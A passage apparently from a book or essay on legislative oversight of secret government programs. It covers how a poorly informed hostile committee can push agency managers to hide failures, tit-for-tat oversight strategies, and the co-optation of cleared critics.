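
Surrogates also lose their influence when the government no longer needs them. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets.

### When opposition backfires

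Agencies tell committees many things voluntarily, and they may tell a hostile committee less. In the game above, suppose the committee is wrong 20 percent of the time about whether managers are honest. Honest managers then score 3.2 on average and those who hide failures score 2.6, so managers do better by being honest. If the committee is wrong 30 percent of the time, the scores are 2.8 and 2.9, so managers do slightly better by hiding failures. A badly informed critic can therefore make managers more secretive by punishing honest ones and missing those who hide failures.

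Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit-for-tat, in which the overseer cooperates until the other side cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it cooperates again. Barry Goldwater reacted similarly to the mining of Nicaragua's harbors. But tit-for-tat depends on discovering the cheating, and he learned of the mining only afterward.

Critics may also become less hostile once they are inside. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that groups with no part in decisions often settle for symbolic victories because they can't get anything else. A group with influence has more to lose from a pointless fight. But that influence could also make a cleared critic reluctant to offend the managers, especially if they help decide whether he keeps his clearance. Congress could reduce that danger by giving him a fixed term and having someone outside the program settle disputes over his access.
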